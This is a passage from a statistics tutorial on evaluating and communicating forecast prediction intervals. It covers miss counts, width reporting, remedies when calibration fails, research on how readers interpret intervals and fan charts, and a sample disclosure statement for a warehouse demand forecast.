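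The last count is of misses in each **tail**, above and below the interval. Suppose that 20 of the electricity company's 25 misses had loads above the interval. If misses were equally likely on each side, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.4%, although such splits are more common when misses are bunched together. The guarantee of an absolute-error interval allows this imbalance, but it matters to a company that worries about blackouts, because the load exceeded the upper limit on 8% of days rather than the 5% the company might have assumed.

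### Width

Infinite intervals raise overall coverage. If 50 of 250 intervals are infinite and there are 25 misses, overall coverage is 90%, but the finite intervals cover only 87.5%. Infinite intervals also make the mean width infinite, as in the electricity results. The median still shows how wide a typical interval is, but it stays finite unless at least half the intervals are infinite. A report should therefore give the median, the mean of the finite widths, and the number of infinite and empty intervals.

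Users also need a benchmark to judge whether the intervals are narrow enough. A simple benchmark uses last week's demand, or demand in the same week last year, as the forecast and calibrates a split conformal interval on its errors. Both sets of intervals must use the same coverage level and test period. If the more complex model's intervals are no narrower at similar coverage, or their Winkler score is no better, the model offers no improvement over the benchmark.

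### What to do when a check fails

| Failure | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many or too few misses throughout | errors have grown or shrunk since calibration | recalibrate on recent errors |
| Misses concentrated in conditions known in advance | one threshold for easy and hard cases | divide errors by their predicted size, or calibrate each group separately |
| Misses bunched after changes nobody could foresee | calibration reacts too slowly | switch to an adaptive method |
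| Misses mostly on one side | biased forecaster or skewed errors | refit the forecaster, or calibrate on signed errors |
| Too many misses at long horizons only | one list of errors for all horizons | calibrate each horizon separately |
| Infinite intervals | too few errors for the level, or steps that are too large | collect more errors, reduce the step size or lower the level |
| Intervals no narrower than the benchmark | poor forecaster or score | improve it, or use the benchmark |

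Recalibrating on the whole year would change little for the electricity company, because its overall miss rate is already right. Adaptive conformal inference would react late to both the start and the end of the heatwave. Weather forecasts predict hot days, so the best remedy is a score that accounts for temperature.

If none of these remedies works, the user can keep the intervals and report a lower coverage level. Suppose "90%" intervals missed 40 of 250 outcomes, for coverage of 84%. If the misses were independent and conditions stay the same, the user can be 95% confident that true coverage is at least about 80%, so 80% is a safer level to report than 84%.

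After any such change, the count of misses has to start again, because the old record influenced the choice of the new procedure and can no longer be used to test it.

### How readers use intervals

An accurate interval can still fail if its readers dislike or misunderstand it. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, report an earlier experiment in which people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Respondents were told that the answer was 159, but 90% still preferred the narrow range, which did not contain it.

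This suggests that forecasters face pressure to publish narrow ranges. It doesn't show that readers would prefer an 80% interval to a 90% one, because the wide range was almost useless and neither range came with a probability. Yaniv and Foster point out that readers reward a forecast's precision immediately but its accuracy later. People's own ranges are also much too narrow. When 43 students gave 95% intervals for 42 general-knowledge quantities, the intervals contained the answer only 43% of the time.

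Readers also tend to judge a forecast right or wrong by whether the outcome falls within the interval. In four experiments on predictions of events such as floods and volcanic eruptions, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018, *The boundary effect*) found that people judged a forecast accurate if the outcome was inside the range or on its boundary, largely regardless of how close it was to the most likely value. A forecaster who publishes 90% intervals should therefore say beforehand how many misses to expect.

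#### Production decisions

Intervals do not automatically improve decisions. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked participants to set next week's production for a series of products. Making one unit too few cost either twice or half as much as making one too many. Participants received a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. The intervals did not improve decisions, and they made participants less likely to adjust properly for the unequal costs.

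The task was hard because neither interval showed the output the planner needed to choose. Under the newsvendor rule, when underproduction costs twice as much as overproduction, the best output is the 67% quantile of demand. If demand is normally distributed, that quantile lies 64% of the way from the centre to the top of a 50% interval, but only 22% of the way to the top of a 95% interval. Goodwin and colleagues calculated that a simple rule applied to 85% intervals would have given nearly optimal decisions.

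In a later experiment, reported in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found that participants who received scenarios as well as past demand made production decisions further from the optimum than those who received only past demand. Forecasters who know the costs should therefore give planners the relevant quantile directly.

#### Weather forecasts

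Intervals worked better for temperature forecasts. Savelli and Joslyn's *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013) compared them with single-value forecasts in three experiments. People given intervals were better at identifying unreliable forecasts, expected a narrower range of outcomes and were more decisive about precautions. Unlike the production planners, they did not have to use a ratio of costs to find a point inside the interval.

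Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, warn that people often don't realise a graphic shows uncertainty and read it as a forecast of a definite quantity. Many studies can't detect this mistake because researchers tell participants what the graphic means. Words can be misread too, and the review cites research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%. A published interval should therefore come with its probability as a number and a written explanation of its two ends.

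#### Inflation forecasts

In 2024 the economist Ben Bernanke recommended in a review that the Bank of England stop publishing fan charts, which show bands of increasing probability around a central forecast. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues have since tested such charts in two experiments (*Anchors aweigh?*, 2026).

In the first, 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts each saw five forecasts of inflation in different formats. The public found a point forecast easiest to understand (average rating 4.9 out of 7) and the fan chart second easiest (4.1). But half of the public thought the point forecast showed little uncertainty, although it contained no information about uncertainty. Fan charts best conveyed both the central forecast and the uncertainty around it.

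The second experiment showed 1,600 people a central bank forecast, a forecast error and then a revised forecast. The forecasts were either point forecasts or fan charts covering 70% or 90% of the distribution. People who saw point forecasts initially had expectations slightly closer to the bank's, but a large error eliminated this advantage. Fan charts reduced the damage from the error. People underestimated the uncertainty of inflation throughout, but fan charts made their beliefs more realistic, especially the 90% charts. The forecasts were hypothetical and there was only one error, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through years of forecast errors.

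### One level or several

A high coverage level better shows readers how far wrong a forecast can be, but it is a poor guide to the middle of the distribution. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 students intervals for annual rainfall at 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. All four intervals implied the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches. The students estimated the chance that rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%.

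Their estimates were fairly accurate after the 60% and 75% intervals and too low after the other two. With a 95% interval, 94 students gave answers that best fitted a flat distribution, as if every value inside were equally likely, compared with only 32 students with a 60% interval. At the high levels, students with high mathematics scores made larger errors than the others. All the students had to answer within about 20 seconds, so people with more time to think might do better.

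Two levels, such as 50% and 90%, are a reasonable choice for a general audience. In the first inflation experiment, a fan chart with bands at 70% and 90% did better than a plain 99% range, though the two also differed in design and level. Each extra level adds a number to explain and a record to keep. If readers have one known decision to make, a single interval or limit at the level their costs justify is better.

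### What a published interval should state

Readers need to know the coverage level, what the coverage is averaged over, how and on which data the forecaster calibrated the interval, how many misses to expect, and how many have occurred recently. If the forecaster used adaptive conformal inference, the statement accompanying the interval should describe the level as a long-run target and give the step size and the number of infinite intervals. The example below uses invented figures for the warehouse.

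> The demand forecast for the week beginning 7 December 2026 is 200 units, with a 90% prediction interval of 158 to 242 units. The 90% is an average over all weeks, and coverage may be lower in holiday weeks. The planning team calibrated the interval by split conformal prediction on its one-week forecast errors from the 104 weeks between 9 December 2024 and 6 December 2026. It divides each error by its predicted size and recalibrates every week. The coverage level depends on future errors resembling those in the calibration period. Demand should fall outside the interval in about 5 weeks a year, usually between 3 and 7. In the past 52 weeks it did so 7 times, 5 above the interval and 2 below, and 3 of the 7 were in holiday weeks. The median width was 84 units, compared with 120 for intervals based on the previous week's demand, and no interval was infinite.
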